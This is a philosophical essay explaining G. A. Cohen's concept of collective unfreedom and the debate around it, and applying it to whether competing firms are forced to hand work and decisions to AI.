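# Collective unfreedom when each firm could refuse automation but not all could

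## Cohen's locked room: each free to leave, not all

In political philosophy, collective unfreedom is the position of a group whose members could each do something that they could not all do. The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) set out the idea in a 1983 paper, *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom*. He asked whether workers under capitalism are free to leave the working class when some do leave but most could not do so together. A similar question arises for firms that compete by handing work and decisions to AI. Are they free to keep humans in charge if any one of them could do so but not all of them?

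Competition is the reason to doubt that all firms could refuse automation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might lose influence over economies and states without any sudden takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control to AI, perhaps until they cannot compete at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes control passing to AI through a series of small, sensible-looking decisions, in which replacing human managers comes to seem inevitable because a firm that declines is immediately at a disadvantage. Both are forecasts, and neither establishes how many firms could hold out. Perhaps none could, or perhaps a handful could by selling to customers who will pay extra for a human decision, though there are too few such customers to sustain a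 whole industry. An industry with room for only a handful is in roughly the position Cohen described.

### Replacing workers and surrendering decisions

A firm refuses automation when it keeps human workers or human decision-makers where its rivals hand the task to AI. Human control means that people can understand, correct and reverse the decisions that matter, not just that they keep their jobs. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act provides a rough checklist. The people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

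Automation can eliminate jobs without removing human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that a high level of automation can exist alongside a high level of human control, a view that *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets beside older research on dividing tasks between people and machines. For example, a warehouse might have no human staff on the floor, but its owner could still see why the goods move as they do and change the rule by the afternoon. Economists' models of competitive automation often cover only the jobs. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each of several competing firms chooses what share of its workforce to replace with AI, and in the extreme case every firm replaces everyone. Who then decides on prices or investments is a separate question.

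People can also lose control while keeping their jobs. Fortune (2026) describes a San Francisco shop run by Andon Labs, where an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers to handle store operations. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, but the company's Lukas Petersson says there are zero human "decision-makers". A milder version is already common. In an employer survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, 90% of managers in the United States said their firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure was 40% in Japan. These figures include both software that supports managers and software that does their job, so they don't show how many firms have handed decisions over to software.

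Human approval doesn't guarantee human control either. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader gives the example of a recruiter who approves an AI-generated shortlist. The recruiter has the authority to choose, but the system has already ranked the candidates and set the default. People seem to distinguish between doing a task and having authority over it when their own affairs are at stake. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about handing 45 everyday and work tasks to AI agents. Many would let the agent do much of the work if they kept some oversight or the final say. The survey covers what individuals want, which may be a poor guide to what a firm under pressure will do.

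### The claim that workers are forced

Marx defined a proletarian, a member of the working class, as a producer who has nothing to sell except his labour power, and he concluded that such a person is forced to sell it. Cohen asked whether this is true. He allowed that a person can be forced to do something even when there are alternatives, as long as none of them is acceptable, though this test has its own difficulties.

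Defenders of capitalism reply to Marx that workers do have an acceptable alternative, because some workers take it. Some immigrants arrive in Britain with no money and few contacts, work punishing hours, and end up owning a shop. If they could do it, so could many of the workers who began with as much or more and remained wage workers. Cohen thought this reply had real force and that the left had dismissed it too quickly.

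One could reply that the future shopkeeper was still forced to sell his labour for as long as he remained a worker. Cohen rejected this reply because it reduces Marx's claim to almost nothing. Marx meant that a worker must go on selling his labour for some time to come. Someone who has to work on Tuesday but could leave the working class by Wednesday is not forced in that sense.

A more promising reply is that capitalism needs a large workforce and can support only a limited number of shopkeepers, so most workers will remain workers whatever they do. The reply concludes that most workers are forced to remain workers. Cohen accepted everything except this conclusion. He argued that although most of the class must stay, it doesn't follow that any particular worker who stays is forced to, and he illustrated the point with an imagined room.

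### Ten people and one key

Ten people are in a room whose only exit is a heavy locked door. A single heavy key lies on the floor, nearer to some than to others. Each of the ten is strong enough to carry it to the door and, with effort, can work out how to open it. But a jailer has fitted devices that let only one person through before the door shuts, and nobody inside can open it again. So at least nine people will stay in the room whatever happens.

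Now suppose that nobody tries to leave. Cohen suggested that the room may be comfortable, the ten may be lazy, or each may wrongly believe that the others would snatch the key away. The reason doesn't matter to the argument, as long as nobody is going for the key and nobody would interfere with a person who did.

Each of the ten is free to pick up the key and walk out, because none of the other nine is trying to get it and none would stop her if she went for it. So no one of them is forced to remain, although at least nine must stay and, as things are, all ten will.

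Every passenger on a platform may be able to take the last empty seat on a train, but it doesn't follow that they can all sit in it. Likewise, "for every person, it is possible that this person leaves" does not imply "it is possible that every person leaves". The numbers reply involves the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction, because the fact that not everyone can leave does not imply that those who stay are unable to.

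In the original story nobody leaves the room, whereas some workers do become shopkeepers. Cohen therefore told a second version, with two doors and two keys. One person leaves through one of the doors, and the other nine sit still as before. Eight people must now remain whatever happens, and nine in fact do. Each of those nine is free to leave, because a door is still available that nobody is trying to use. The argument therefore does not require everyone to stay, only that one exit is left unused.

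Cohen applied this to the British working class of his day in two short arguments. The first is that there are more exits from the working class than workers trying to leave it, so British workers are individually free to leave. The second is that there are very few exits and very many workers, so British workers are collectively unfree to leave. Cohen thought both arguments were sound, but he expected people on the right to applaud the first and object to the second, and people on the left to do the reverse.

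Each person can be free to leave even when not all can, because individual freedom depends on how many people are trying to leave, while collective freedom depends on the size of the group. Suppose *t* people in a group of *n* are trying to leave through *e* exits. If everyone can reach an exit and nobody interferes, each person is free to leave as long as *e* is greater than *t*. Not everyone can leave if *e* is less than *n*. Both conditions hold when *t* < *e* < *n*. In the room with one door, *t*, *e* and *n* are 0, 1 and 10, and in the room with two doors they are 1, 2 and 10. An invented example closer to Cohen's subject is a town with 1,000 workers, 30 openings for small businesses and 20 workers trying to start one. All 20 succeed, and each of the other 980 could have taken one of the ten remaining openings, but no more than 30 of the 1,000 could have started a business.

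Whether the real numbers fall in that order is an empirical question, and the first inequality is easier to doubt than the second. If a worker lacks the skills to run a business, or reasonably thinks the risk of ruin is too high, a spare exit is of little use to her. Cohen discussed both objections, which challenge his claim that workers are individually free but not the logic of the locked-room example.

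Cohen borrowed two phrases from medieval logic to describe the distinction. The ten are free to leave *in sensu diviso*, in the divided sense, because each could go, given what the others are actually doing. They are not free *in sensu composito*, in the compounded sense, because they could not all go, even one after another. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Andreas Schmidt compares Cohen's room with a second prison, where each person can leave without shutting the others in, so all ten could leave in turn. Suppose that nobody leaves that prison either. Both prisons then hold ten people who are each free to go but stay. The only difference is that everyone could leave Schmidt's prison, while at most one person could leave Cohen's room. Anyone who thinks there is less freedom in Cohen's room has to explain it by that difference.

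Cohen explained that each person is free to leave only as long as none of the others uses the same freedom. If one person leaves, the other nine can't. He therefore held that there is a great deal of unfreedom in the room, even though no single person in it is unfree to leave.

### Why solidarity reveals the unfreedom

A sceptic might say that nobody in the room has anything to complain about, since each could leave and prefers to stay. Cohen responded by changing why they stay. Laziness, contentment and fear all concern what a person wants for herself, but people who share a hardship sometimes care about each other's fate. In his revised version, the ten feel some solidarity, and none would be satisfied with an escape that left the rest behind.

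Each of them is still free to leave, because the others would not stop a person who took the key, though they might despise her. But if the ten demanded their freedom, the jailer could hardly reply that they already had it, even though each of them, taken individually, does. They evidently lack the possibility of all getting out.

Cohen thought it absurd to suggest that the ten people's solidarity causes their lack of collective freedom, since the solidarity is a response to that lack. If they became idle and indifferent to each other again, the door would still open only once, and at most one of them could leave. So if they are collectively unfree when they care about each other, they were also collectively unfree before, and solidarity only made this hard to overlook.

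Whether an individual is free to leave depends partly on what the others are inclined to do. If all ten wanted the key badly enough to fight over it, most of them would not be free to take it. Their collective unfreedom, however, depends on the door and not on anyone's inclinations. Cohen acknowledged using facts about workers' wishes to reach a conclusion about their objective position, and he saw nothing wrong in it. Because few people try to leave, an exit does stay clear for each of the rest.

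The solidarity argument establishes that the obstacle already existed. It gives less support for calling that obstacle unfreedom, and several critics have denied that the term applies.

### How much unfreedom, and who shares in it

By Cohen's definition, a group suffers from collective unfreedom with respect to a type of action if and only if its members cannot all perform it. This can be so even if each member individually could.

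Collective unfreedom comes in degrees, which depend on the largest share of the group that could perform the action together. The smaller that share, the greater the unfreedom. With ten people and one exit, the share is 1/10. A second exit raises it to 2/10, so the ten are somewhat less unfree.

| Exits for ten people | Most who could leave | Ratio | Free one at a time, if nobody else tries | Collectively unfree |
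|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody | Yes, completely |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | All ten | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | All ten | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | All ten | No |

With no exits, the ten are as collectively unfree as a group can be, but the concept adds little there because each is also individually unfree. Cohen was more interested in the rows for one and two exits, where more people are individually free to leave than can leave together. He called this unfreedom irreducibly collective, since a list of what each individual is free to do would not reveal it. He added that collective unfreedom matters more when the ratio is lower and when the action is more important.

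The ratio also falls as people use up the exits. In the version with two doors, the ten people start with a ratio of 2/10. After one leaves, the remaining nine share one exit, so their ratio is 1/9, or about 0.11. Each departure that uses up an exit leaves the remaining people worse off as a group, even while each of them is still free to leave.

It remains to say which individuals have a part in all this. Put roughly, a person shares in a collective unfreedom when she is so placed that, if enough others used their freedom to do the thing, she would lose hers. A jailer who comes and goes with his own key doesn't share in it on this account, because no number of departures would cost him anything. Cohen's exact condition has two parts. A person shares in a collective unfreedom to do something if she belongs to a set of *n* people such that:

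- no more than *m* of them, where *m* is less than *n*, are free to do it all together; and
- whichever *m* of them did it, the remaining *n* − *m* would then be unfree to do it.

With ten people and one exit, *n* is 10 and *m* is 1. Whoever leaves, the other nine are stuck. Any of the ten could be among those nine, so all ten share in the unfreedom, even the person sitting nearest the key. With two exits, *m* is 2. Any of 45 different pairs might get out, and each pair leaves eight people behind. All ten still share in the unfreedom, but a given person is left behind in 36 of the 45 cases, or eight in ten, compared with nine in ten when there is one exit.

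The condition depends on what would happen if people left, so it can apply to someone who has not lost anything yet. In the original story, the door never opens and each of the ten keeps her individual freedom permanently, but she still shares in the collective unfreedom.

### What individuals can do and what groups can do

Cohen distinguished collective unfreedom from group unfreedom. Collective unfreedom concerns acts that people perform individually, such as leaving a room. Ten people in a room are collectively unfree to leave if not all ten can do so. Workers suffer group unfreedom when they cannot bring about some result by acting together. Cohen's example was the overthrow of capitalism. No individual worker could be free to overthrow capitalism, because it isn't something one person can do, but the working class might be free to do it. The number of exits from the class doesn't determine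 whether it is.

Conversely, people can lack a group freedom without being collectively unfree. Ten people in a room with an unlocked door can all leave, so they are not collectively unfree to leave, but they may still be unable to move the wall by pushing together. To bring about a result as a group, people also need some way of acting together. Collective unfreedom doesn't require this. The ten people in Cohen's room can be collectively unfree without a committee or a vote, and even if they have never spoken to each other.

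An individual can also have a freedom to act with others. Schmidt gives the example of Tim, who is free to skate in an ice-dancing formation only if the other skaters join in. His own skill is not enough. Tim needs the others to take part, whereas each person in the room is free to leave only while the others hold back. The two kinds of freedom are easy to confuse because both depend on what other people choose.

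Firms can be in either position. If some customers will pay for human claims assessors, but too few to support every insurer, a few insurers could keep their assessors and stay in business. Each insurer's freedom to refuse automation then depends on most of the others not refusing, as in the room. In a different market, any insurer that kept its assessors alone might be undercut and ruined, even though all of them could keep their assessors if they all agreed to. Each insurer would then be in Tim's position, lacking willing partners. Saying that "the firms can't refuse" doesn't distinguish between these two markets.

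Cohen's definition fits refusing well, because refusing is something each firm does. In principle, dividing the number of firms in an industry that could refuse together by the total number of firms gives a degree of collective unfreedom. "Humans stay in control" instead describes a joint result. A single bank can keep loan officers who understand its lending decisions and can reverse them, but it can't keep a whole country's lending under human control, any more than one worker can overthrow capitalism. That depends on what many banks, their regulators and their customers do, and whether they can bring it about is a question of group freedom.

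Refusing automation also doesn't guarantee that people keep control of lending across the country. Every bank might refuse by keeping its loan officers, but those officers might approve whatever the software ranks highest. Or a few banks might refuse and keep real control over their own loans, while most borrowers go to banks that don't.

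## Whether collective unfreedom is really unfreedom

Few of Cohen's critics deny that only one of the ten people could leave the locked room, but they disagree about whether this makes the ten unfree. Some think that the ten merely lack an ability, or that a group can't be free or unfree. Others doubt the other half of Cohen's view, that each worker is free to leave the working class.

### A cave without a jailer

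On a common view of freedom, only other people can make someone unfree. A climber with a broken leg is unable to reach the summit, but nobody has made her unfree to reach it. Cohen's room obscures the problem this view raises for collective unfreedom, because a jailer designed the door. Suppose instead that ten people are in a natural cave whose only exit will collapse behind the first person to crawl through. At most one of them can get out, yet nobody planned this or is guarding them. The situation of the working class may be more like the cave than the room, since nobody decided how many small shops a town can support.

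In a note in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, Ehring (1989) lists Cohen's four replies to the critic who says that unfreedom requires human agency. The first is that circumstances can force people to do something even when no human being does. The second is that workers who leave may close the exits behind them, which supplies the human agency. The third is that capitalists also supply it when they enforce their property rights. The fourth is that even if "unfree" is the wrong word, the workers together suffer from a regrettable disability.

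The reply about closing exits is better than the others because it meets the critic's demand. In the cave example, whoever crawls out collapses the passage behind her, and her act stops the other nine from leaving. The reply about circumstances only denies the critic's premise, and the one about disability stops calling the workers' situation unfreedom but still objects to it. Property rights explain why workers need a way out of wage labour, but they don't obviously explain why there are so few ways out.

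This argument has a gap. In Cohen's original story nobody leaves, so nobody has yet stopped anyone else from leaving. If the ten are already unfree while they all stay, the reason must be something the others could do.

An industry with room for only a few firms to refuse automation has the same structure. Each insurer that signs up customers willing to pay for human claims assessors leaves fewer of them for its rivals and, unlike a rockfall, this is something people do. But as long as plenty of those customers remain, no insurer has shut another out.

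### Coaches, conductors and telephones

If every shortage of places makes people unfree, unfreedom is very common. Cohen considered a hotel with 100 guests that offers a coach trip to the first 40 who apply. Only 30 want to go. Each guest is free to go, but they could not all go, so by his definition they are collectively unfree. That sounds odd, because everyone who wants to go can, and ten seats will be left empty.

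Cohen still held that a group can be unfree to do something its members don't all want to do. A person doesn't become free to do something by losing the wish to do it, and he saw no reason why a group should be different. He conceded that the unfreedom is only a technicality if a hotel books one coach for its guests because it expects few takers, and would have booked more for a larger party. If there is only one coach in town, the limit is real whatever the guests want. Collective unfreedom also matters more when the action is important. A city's residents couldn't all be bus conductors, because it needs only so many, but few of them lose anything they care about. Being unable to escape a lifetime of wage labour is more serious.

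The question about coaches also arises for firms. If customers' demand for human decisions would grow as more insurers offered them, the limit on how many insurers could refuse automation would rise with the number that wanted to. If that demand is fixed, the limit stays the same however many want to refuse.

Gray (1988), in *Against Cohen on Proletarian Unfreedom*, pressed this worry with the example of a telephone system. Subscribers can't all make calls at the same time, but we don't usually conclude that telephone users as a class are unfree. The example counts somewhat against Cohen's measure of degree, because if a tenth of subscribers can call at once, the ratio is 0.1, the same as in the room with one exit. Cohen might have accepted that collective unfreedom is this common, since Gray notes that Cohen approved of the philosopher Jon Elster's remark that such structures pervade social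 life.

A better reply is that telephone calls end. All subscribers can make a call today, though not all at the same moment, whereas the people in the room could not all leave, even one after another. Telephone users are therefore collectively unfree only to call simultaneously, which hardly any of them needs to do. Gray's example is a good reason to specify the action and the period before calling anyone unfree. An insurer that keeps its assessors also keeps its share of the willing customers month after month, so a place in that market is more like the exit from the room than a telephone line.

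### Whether each worker could really leave

In 1985 George Brenkert attacked the other half of Cohen's position, the inference that each worker is free to leave the working class because some exits are unused. Cohen restated and defended the inference in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985). It is sound in Cohen's locked-room example, where the key works for anyone who picks it up. For a real working class, it also requires that the unused exits be open to the people who haven't tried them, and counting exits can't establish that.

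Ehring pursued a related doubt with his own prison example. A prisoner who works hard and saves can leave for six months. If he does well outside and also wins a lottery, the prison releases him permanently. The chance of this is 5%, and permanent release is worth 50 to him on an arbitrary scale. Otherwise he goes back inside, which is worth 5, and has to work and save for another year before he can try again. If he stays put, he gets 10 for sure. The expected value of trying is 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 5 = 7.25, which is less than 10 but not terrible. Ehring concluded that such a prisoner is free to leave for a while, yet in an important sense he is forced to remain a prisoner. A worker who opens a shop and soon loses it is in a similar position.

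Cohen's point about the worker who could leave by Wednesday seems to support Ehring. If being forced to remain a worker depends on the longer term, so does leaving, and someone who has to return within the year hasn't really left. So if only 15 of the 30 businesses in the invented town could last, 20 people are competing for 15 lasting exits, and the other 980 workers are no longer free to leave for good.

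An alternative can also carry a serious risk of disaster even when its average outcome is acceptable. A referee for Ehring's article suggested a gamble with an 80% chance of an outcome worth 5 and a 20% chance of one worth 1, where anything below 4 is a disaster. The expected value is 4.2, just above the disaster threshold. The referee thought that such an alternative might be too risky to attempt even though it isn't particularly bad on average.

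Ehring concluded that there is no definite answer to whether workers are forced to sell their labour, because freedom and coercion come in degrees. He argued that individual workers have a reduced degree of freedom. This doesn't change the logic of the room example, but it does affect which real groups resemble the one in the room. An insurer with large reserves might keep its assessors for two years at a loss and then dismiss them. It is free to refuse automation for those two years, but Cohen's argument requires much more than that if the question is who will be making the decisions in ten years.

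### Crowds and companies

The philosopher Frank Hindriks objects to the word "collective". Schmidt reports that Hindriks would call a group free or unfree only if it can make decisions as a group. That would include a company with a board but not ten strangers in a room.

Cohen's claim can be stated in terms of combinations of individual actions, so it doesn't require a group that makes decisions. Each of the ten people can either stay or leave, which makes 1,024 combinations. With the jailer's door, only 11 of these are possible, because either everyone stays or exactly one person leaves. If the door were unlocked, all 1,024 would be possible. Hindriks's objection therefore counts against describing the ten as a single unfree agent, which Cohen didn't need to do.

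By this test, an insurer can be free or unfree in its own right because it has managers and a board, but the insurance industry can't unless some body decides for its members. Someone who says that "the industry" is unfree to refuse automation should mean that certain combinations of refusals are impossible, and should be able to say which ones.

### Two prisons and the sum of freedom

Schmidt leaves Hindriks's objection aside and asks how free a society is as a whole. He answers with a view he calls Individualism, on which a society's freedom is the aggregate of its members' individual freedom. This view therefore does not count collective unfreedom separately.

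He defends this partly on the ground that freedom is valuable to individuals, who use it to pursue their own ideas of a good life and to act on new preferences. He also takes seriously Isaiah Berlin's warning that talk of collective freedom can serve as an excuse for restricting individuals. He adds that if collective unfreedoms counted in their own right, we would need some way to tell which groups matter. A person may belong to a social class and a church, but she also belongs to the set of everyone with her surname.

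The collective unfreedom of firms is hard to measure in practice because the result depends on which group is chosen. Suppose five health insurers could keep human assessors. The ratio of those five to the whole group is 0.25 if the group is 20 health insurers, but 0.025 if it is 200 insurers of all kinds. Cohen's definition applies to both groups and doesn't favour either. It is also unclear whose freedom is at stake, since a firm is not a person. On Schmidt's reasoning, an insurer's loss of freedom matters only if it makes some people less free, such as its staff, owners or customers.

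But individualism makes it hard to explain why Cohen's room has less freedom than Schmidt's second prison, where the door stays open for the others. If we list what each person is free to do and add it up, the two prisons seem to have equal freedom. Schmidt thinks this result is wrong, so the list must leave something out.

One remedy is to say that a person is free to leave only if everyone else could leave as well. But then Gray's telephone example becomes a problem again. Subscribers can't all call at once, so none of them would be free to make a call.

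The philosopher Ian Carter measures freedom by counting the sets of things that a person can do together. A gunman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either, but not both. Carter also gives more weight to freedoms that a person is more likely to have. His measure explains why workers are less free than the well-off, even if any worker could move up. Moving up usually requires long hours, thrift or debt, and it is less likely to succeed than staying rich. The measure doesn't distinguish between the two prisons, though, because nobody in either is going to leave and get in anyone else's way.

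Matthew Kramer makes more progress by considering the quality of freedoms as well as their quantity. Someone who moves from Schmidt's prison to Cohen's loses the freedom to leave without trapping the others, and gains the freedom to leave and trap them. Kramer holds that the lost freedom is worth more, since being able to act without doing other people great harm is valuable. Each person therefore has less freedom overall in Cohen's room than in Schmidt's prison, and the group's total is lower too. This also fits Cohen's story about solidarity.

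### Depending on people who sit still

Schmidt thinks Kramer has explained half of the problem. Each person in the room can trap the others but also risks being trapped. To isolate the risk, Schmidt describes a prison that holds nine justly convicted criminals and you, who are innocent. Anyone who leaves locks the rest in. The convicts would then serve exactly the sentences they deserve, while you would stay for life. You may leave only after waiting two hours to see whether anyone else does, and nobody does.

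You would not wrong the convicts by leaving, so Kramer has no reason to consider you less free to leave. Yet for two hours your future depends entirely on what nine other people feel like doing.

Schmidt explains the loss with the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known defender is Philip Pettit. On this theory, a person is less free when someone else has dominating power over her, meaning that they can interfere with her choices and she doesn't control this power. This is true even if they never use it. For example, a slave with a kind master can do as she likes only as long as the master stays kind.

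Power over someone is harmless if that person can control it. A friend can turn up at your house uninvited, but you can keep the door shut, ask her to go, or rely on the police if she lets herself in while you are away. People in Cohen's room can control the others' power only by leaving first, which imprisons the other nine. Once someone else has left, the rest can do nothing. So each of the ten is dominated by the others, even though they all have equal power. In Schmidt's second prison, nobody can trap anybody. Schmidt concludes that people in Cohen's room have less individual freedom, which explains the difference without any irreducibly collective unfreedom.

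Carter and Kramer would dispute this. They hold that power reduces freedom only by making interference more likely, so a power that nobody will ever use doesn't reduce freedom. Schmidt replies that the amount of domination isn't proportional to the chance of interference. More examples of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, because both sides describe the same prisoners and differ over whether an unused power matters. Someone who sides with Carter and Kramer can still say that Cohen's room is worse, but has to rely on Kramer's explanation or Cohen's.

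### Rivals as jailers

Do firms hold this kind of power over each other? The cases so far differ in how many people must act before someone loses an option, and in how long the loss lasts. In the last row of the table, a hypothetical industry has room for five insurers to refuse automation, and three already do.

| Case | Others who must act before someone loses the option | How long the loss lasts |
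|---|---|---|
| Room with one exit | 1 | For good |
| Room with two exits, nobody gone | 2 | For good |
| Coach with 40 seats, 30 guests going | 10 | Until the next trip |
| Telephone system | Enough callers to fill every line | Until a line is free |
| Five places for refusing insurers, three filled | 2 | While the others keep their customers |

In Schmidt's view, telephone users have almost no power over one another, because blocking a call takes a great many of them and they don't coordinate to do it. The telephone also gives people options they would otherwise lack. The insurers are somewhere in between. No single rival can shut out an insurer considering refusal, but two could, and if four insurers already refused, one more would be enough.

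Even then the power is weaker than in the room, because an insurer can protect itself by refusing early, and winning customers from competitors is much less serious than condemning them to prison. Pettit also holds that people aren't dominated when their options depend on what several others want for unrelated reasons. A rival that keeps its assessors is usually trying to attract customers, and doesn't care whether other insurers could do the same. Schmidt is somewhat sceptical of Pettit's distinction, but if it holds, ordinary competition for a few places isn't domination.

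Schmidt doesn't apply his prison analysis to workers either. A worker who leaves the working class doesn't take away every other worker's freedom, and employers have far more power over workers than workers have over each other. A similar point probably holds for firms. If anyone dominates an insurer's choice about its assessors, it is more likely to be a large client that could cancel its contract than one of 20 competitors. Often, though, the pressure comes from all the firms' prices together, and no particular company is responsible for it.

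### Whether a market can dominate anyone

According to Kandiyali's *Should Socialists be Republicans?*, the political theorist William Clare Roberts thinks the market itself is a source of domination. Roberts sees market pressures as the combined decisions of countless unknown buyers and sellers. Everyone who depends on the market, including capitalists, has to submit to those decisions, and nobody can contest them.

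Kandiyali doubts that this is domination in the republican sense, because only an agent can dominate, and a scattered mass of buyers and sellers has no single will. The pressure also isn't arbitrary. It restricts the arbitrary choices of the powerful, such as owners deciding whether to cut wages or bring in labour-saving technology, because owners who keep defying the market are likely to go out of business.

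Kandiyali thinks an older idea, freedom as self-determination, explains the complaint better. Suppose a lottery settled all economic outcomes. Nobody would be subject to another person's will, so a republican would have to call people free, but the decisions they lived by still wouldn't be their own. Kandiyali finds the republican theory most useful inside the workplace, where a boss has power over employees even without abusing it. Applied to automation, this suggests that firms can copy their competitors without being dominated by anyone, but that people may still have lost control of decisions they ought to be making.

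Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, agrees that a structure can't dominate anyone but argues that domination can still be structural. If a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out, one individual dominates another. If someone has been pushing women, and only women, into pits, the man's power over her is part of a structure. Vrousalis calls whoever does the pushing a regulator, and says a social role or norm can also be one. He thinks that owners dominate workers under capitalism, and that the state helps keep the arrangement in place. Owners have this power collectively without needing to plan or act together.

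The regulator also limits what the dominators can do. Vrousalis denies that this makes them unfree as dominators, just as the constraints on prison guards don't turn the guards into prisoners. An employer that replaces its staff under pressure from competitors could therefore still dominate them. *Structural domination in the labor market* also keeps agents in its account of domination. It argues that the usual republican principle is too narrow to cover domination that societies produce unintentionally, but that a theory without agents may be unable to explain how such domination persists.

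Cordelli (2025), in *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?*, argues that the wrong of capitalism is alienation rather than domination. In Cordelli's account, private investors decide what to fund according to the profits they expect, so citizens have no collective say over the future and can't see their society as something they made together. Cordelli holds that worker ownership of firms wouldn't be enough to end this alienation. By that argument, an insurer's staff could own the company and the public would still have no say in how far insurers rely on AI.

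### Which versions survive

Cohen's concept is easiest to defend as a claim about which combinations of choices are possible. This claim doesn't require a jailer, a group decision or a theory of power, and the telephone example doesn't refute it as long as it specifies an action and a period. The word "unfreedom" is most defensible when people's own acts use up the available places, as when insurers that refuse automation sign the few willing customers. The further charge that firms dominate one another is plausible only when very few places are left or one company controls access to them. It poorly describes a large market where each firm responds to everyone's prices.

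The claim that each firm could refuse automation is more open to objection than the claim that not all could. Room in the market for more firms that don't automate doesn't prove that each firm could refuse, because some might go bankrupt if they did.

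## When a firm counts as forced to automate

An insurer that would go bankrupt if it kept its human claims assessors has a better case for saying it is forced to automate than one that would only earn less. This follows from Cohen's test for whether someone is forced, under which an alternative is unacceptable only if it is both particularly bad and worse than the course the person takes. A graduate who takes the better of two good jobs isn't forced to take it, because the other job is worse but still good. A driver who has to use one of two equally dangerous roads isn't forced to use the left one, because the right one is particularly bad but no worse.

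Higher profits from automation don't show that a firm was forced to automate. If an insurer would earn a margin of 7% with software and 4% with assessors, refusing to automate is the worse option but not a particularly bad one. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, automating is each firm's most profitable choice whatever its rivals do, but that doesn't settle whether a firm could tolerate the results of refusing.

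### Lawful rivals and risky exits

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. Suppose everyone in a town has married except two people, who can either marry each other or stay single. In Nozick's view, the two choose voluntarily because everyone else was entitled to marry as they did. By the same reasoning, lawful competition could never force a firm to automate, even if its only alternative was bankruptcy.

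Cohen rejected this view because it implies that a rightly imprisoned criminal is not forced to stay in prison. The cell door keeps him in whether or not he deserves it. If rivals acted within their rights, a firm may have no complaint against them, but it may still have had no acceptable alternative to automating.

A firm can also be forced to automate without anyone forcing it. The philosopher David Zimmerman analysed coercive wage offers as cases in which an employer blocks a worker's way to something better. He imagined a worker stranded on an island who starts building a boat from materials nobody owns, until the local capitalist has it smashed. In another version, the capitalist quickly acquires all the boat-building materials. But in *More on Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman conceded that he had concentrated too much on coercive agents, and that circumstances might force people to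 accept a wage offer when no person or group was coercing them.

A software supplier would be like the capitalist who corners the boat-building materials if it bought every claims system designed for human assessors and closed them all. An insurer that simply wins customers with lower prices is not like that capitalist.

Chaim Tannenbaum objected that Cohen's example of the immigrant shopkeepers leaves out risk. A worker can only choose to try to own a successful shop, and if the attempt is risky enough, she may be forced to remain a worker even though some who tried have prospered.

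The objection also applies to firms. One insurer that thrives with human assessors doesn't prove that another would, since firms that survived are easier to find than firms that failed. The second insurer has to judge its chances before it knows the outcome. The same risk affects people differently. An investor with shares in 500 companies would barely notice if one failed, while a founder who had mortgaged her house to start that company might lose nearly everything.

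### This quarter and the next five years

Cohen pointed out that a claim that someone is forced to do something refers to both the time when she is forced and the time when she has to do it. These times can be far apart. An insurer that keeps its assessors by drawing on its reserves is not forced to automate this quarter. But if it has £12 million in reserves and loses £3 million a year, the money will run out in four years, so it can't keep the assessors for five unless its costs, its customers or its rivals change.

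Managers who say they have no choice should therefore say over what period. In four years, a firm could look for customers who will pay more, or a government could change the rules. But rivals' costs could also fall further in that time, and the firm's reserves would then run out sooner.

A firm can also lose its freedom to refuse automation by automating. If the insurer dismisses its assessors now, by the third year it may employ nobody who can judge a claim without the software, and it may not be able to train new people in time. It would then be forced to keep using the software, but only because of an earlier decision that it was free not to make.

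### Marx's manufacturers

The best-known argument that competition forces firms to change how they produce comes from Marx's *Capital, Volume One*. In his example, a manufacturer's workers make 12 articles in a 12-hour day, and each sells for one shilling (12 pence). Materials and equipment cost six shillings a day and wages cost five, leaving a profit of one shilling. One capitalist then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same 12 hours. He pays the same wages but spends 12 shillings on materials and equipment, and he cuts his price to ten pence because he has twice as many articles to sell.

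Marx calculated that this capitalist makes three shillings a day at the new price. His figures also show what happens to a rival who keeps the old method and matches the price, assuming both sell everything they make.

| Price of an article | Daily profit with the new method | Daily profit with the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pence | 7 shillings | 1 shilling |
| 10 pence | 3 shillings | Loss of 1 shilling |
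| 9 pence | 1 shilling | Loss of 2 shillings |

At ten pence, the rival is already losing money. Once the new method is in general use, the price falls to nine pence, and the innovator's profit returns to the original one shilling a day. Anyone still using the old method now loses two shillings a day. Marx called this a "coercive law of competition" that forces the other capitalists to adopt the method. Elsewhere in the book he made a similar point about overwork, which he thought did not depend on whether an individual capitalist was kind or cruel.

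The argument is sound for the market Marx describes because in that market the new method greatly reduces costs, the innovator passes much of the saving on to customers, customers don't care how an article is made, and the rival has almost no reserves. Other markets may lack these features. An insurer could keep its assessors if the software saved little, if competitors kept the savings as profit, or if enough customers would pay for a human decision.

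Manufacturers also have an interest in exaggerating the pressure they are under. Marx describes how British silk manufacturers responded to limits on child labour in 1833. They said their works would stop if they could not employ children of any age for ten hours a day, because they could not find enough children over 13. They won an exemption. According to Marx, an investigation later showed that their claim was a deliberate lie, yet they kept young children spinning silk for ten hours a day for another ten years.

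The same chapter contains a more convincing claim to be forced. In the late 1840s the factory inspector Leonard Horner questioned men who were working 12 to 15 hours a day. Most said they would much rather work ten hours for less pay, but that if they refused the longer hours, others from the many people out of work would immediately take their places. Unemployment was worse than long hours and also particularly bad, so these men meet Cohen's test. The silk manufacturers would have met it only if their claim had been true, and even then it would have depended on what closing the works meant for their owners.

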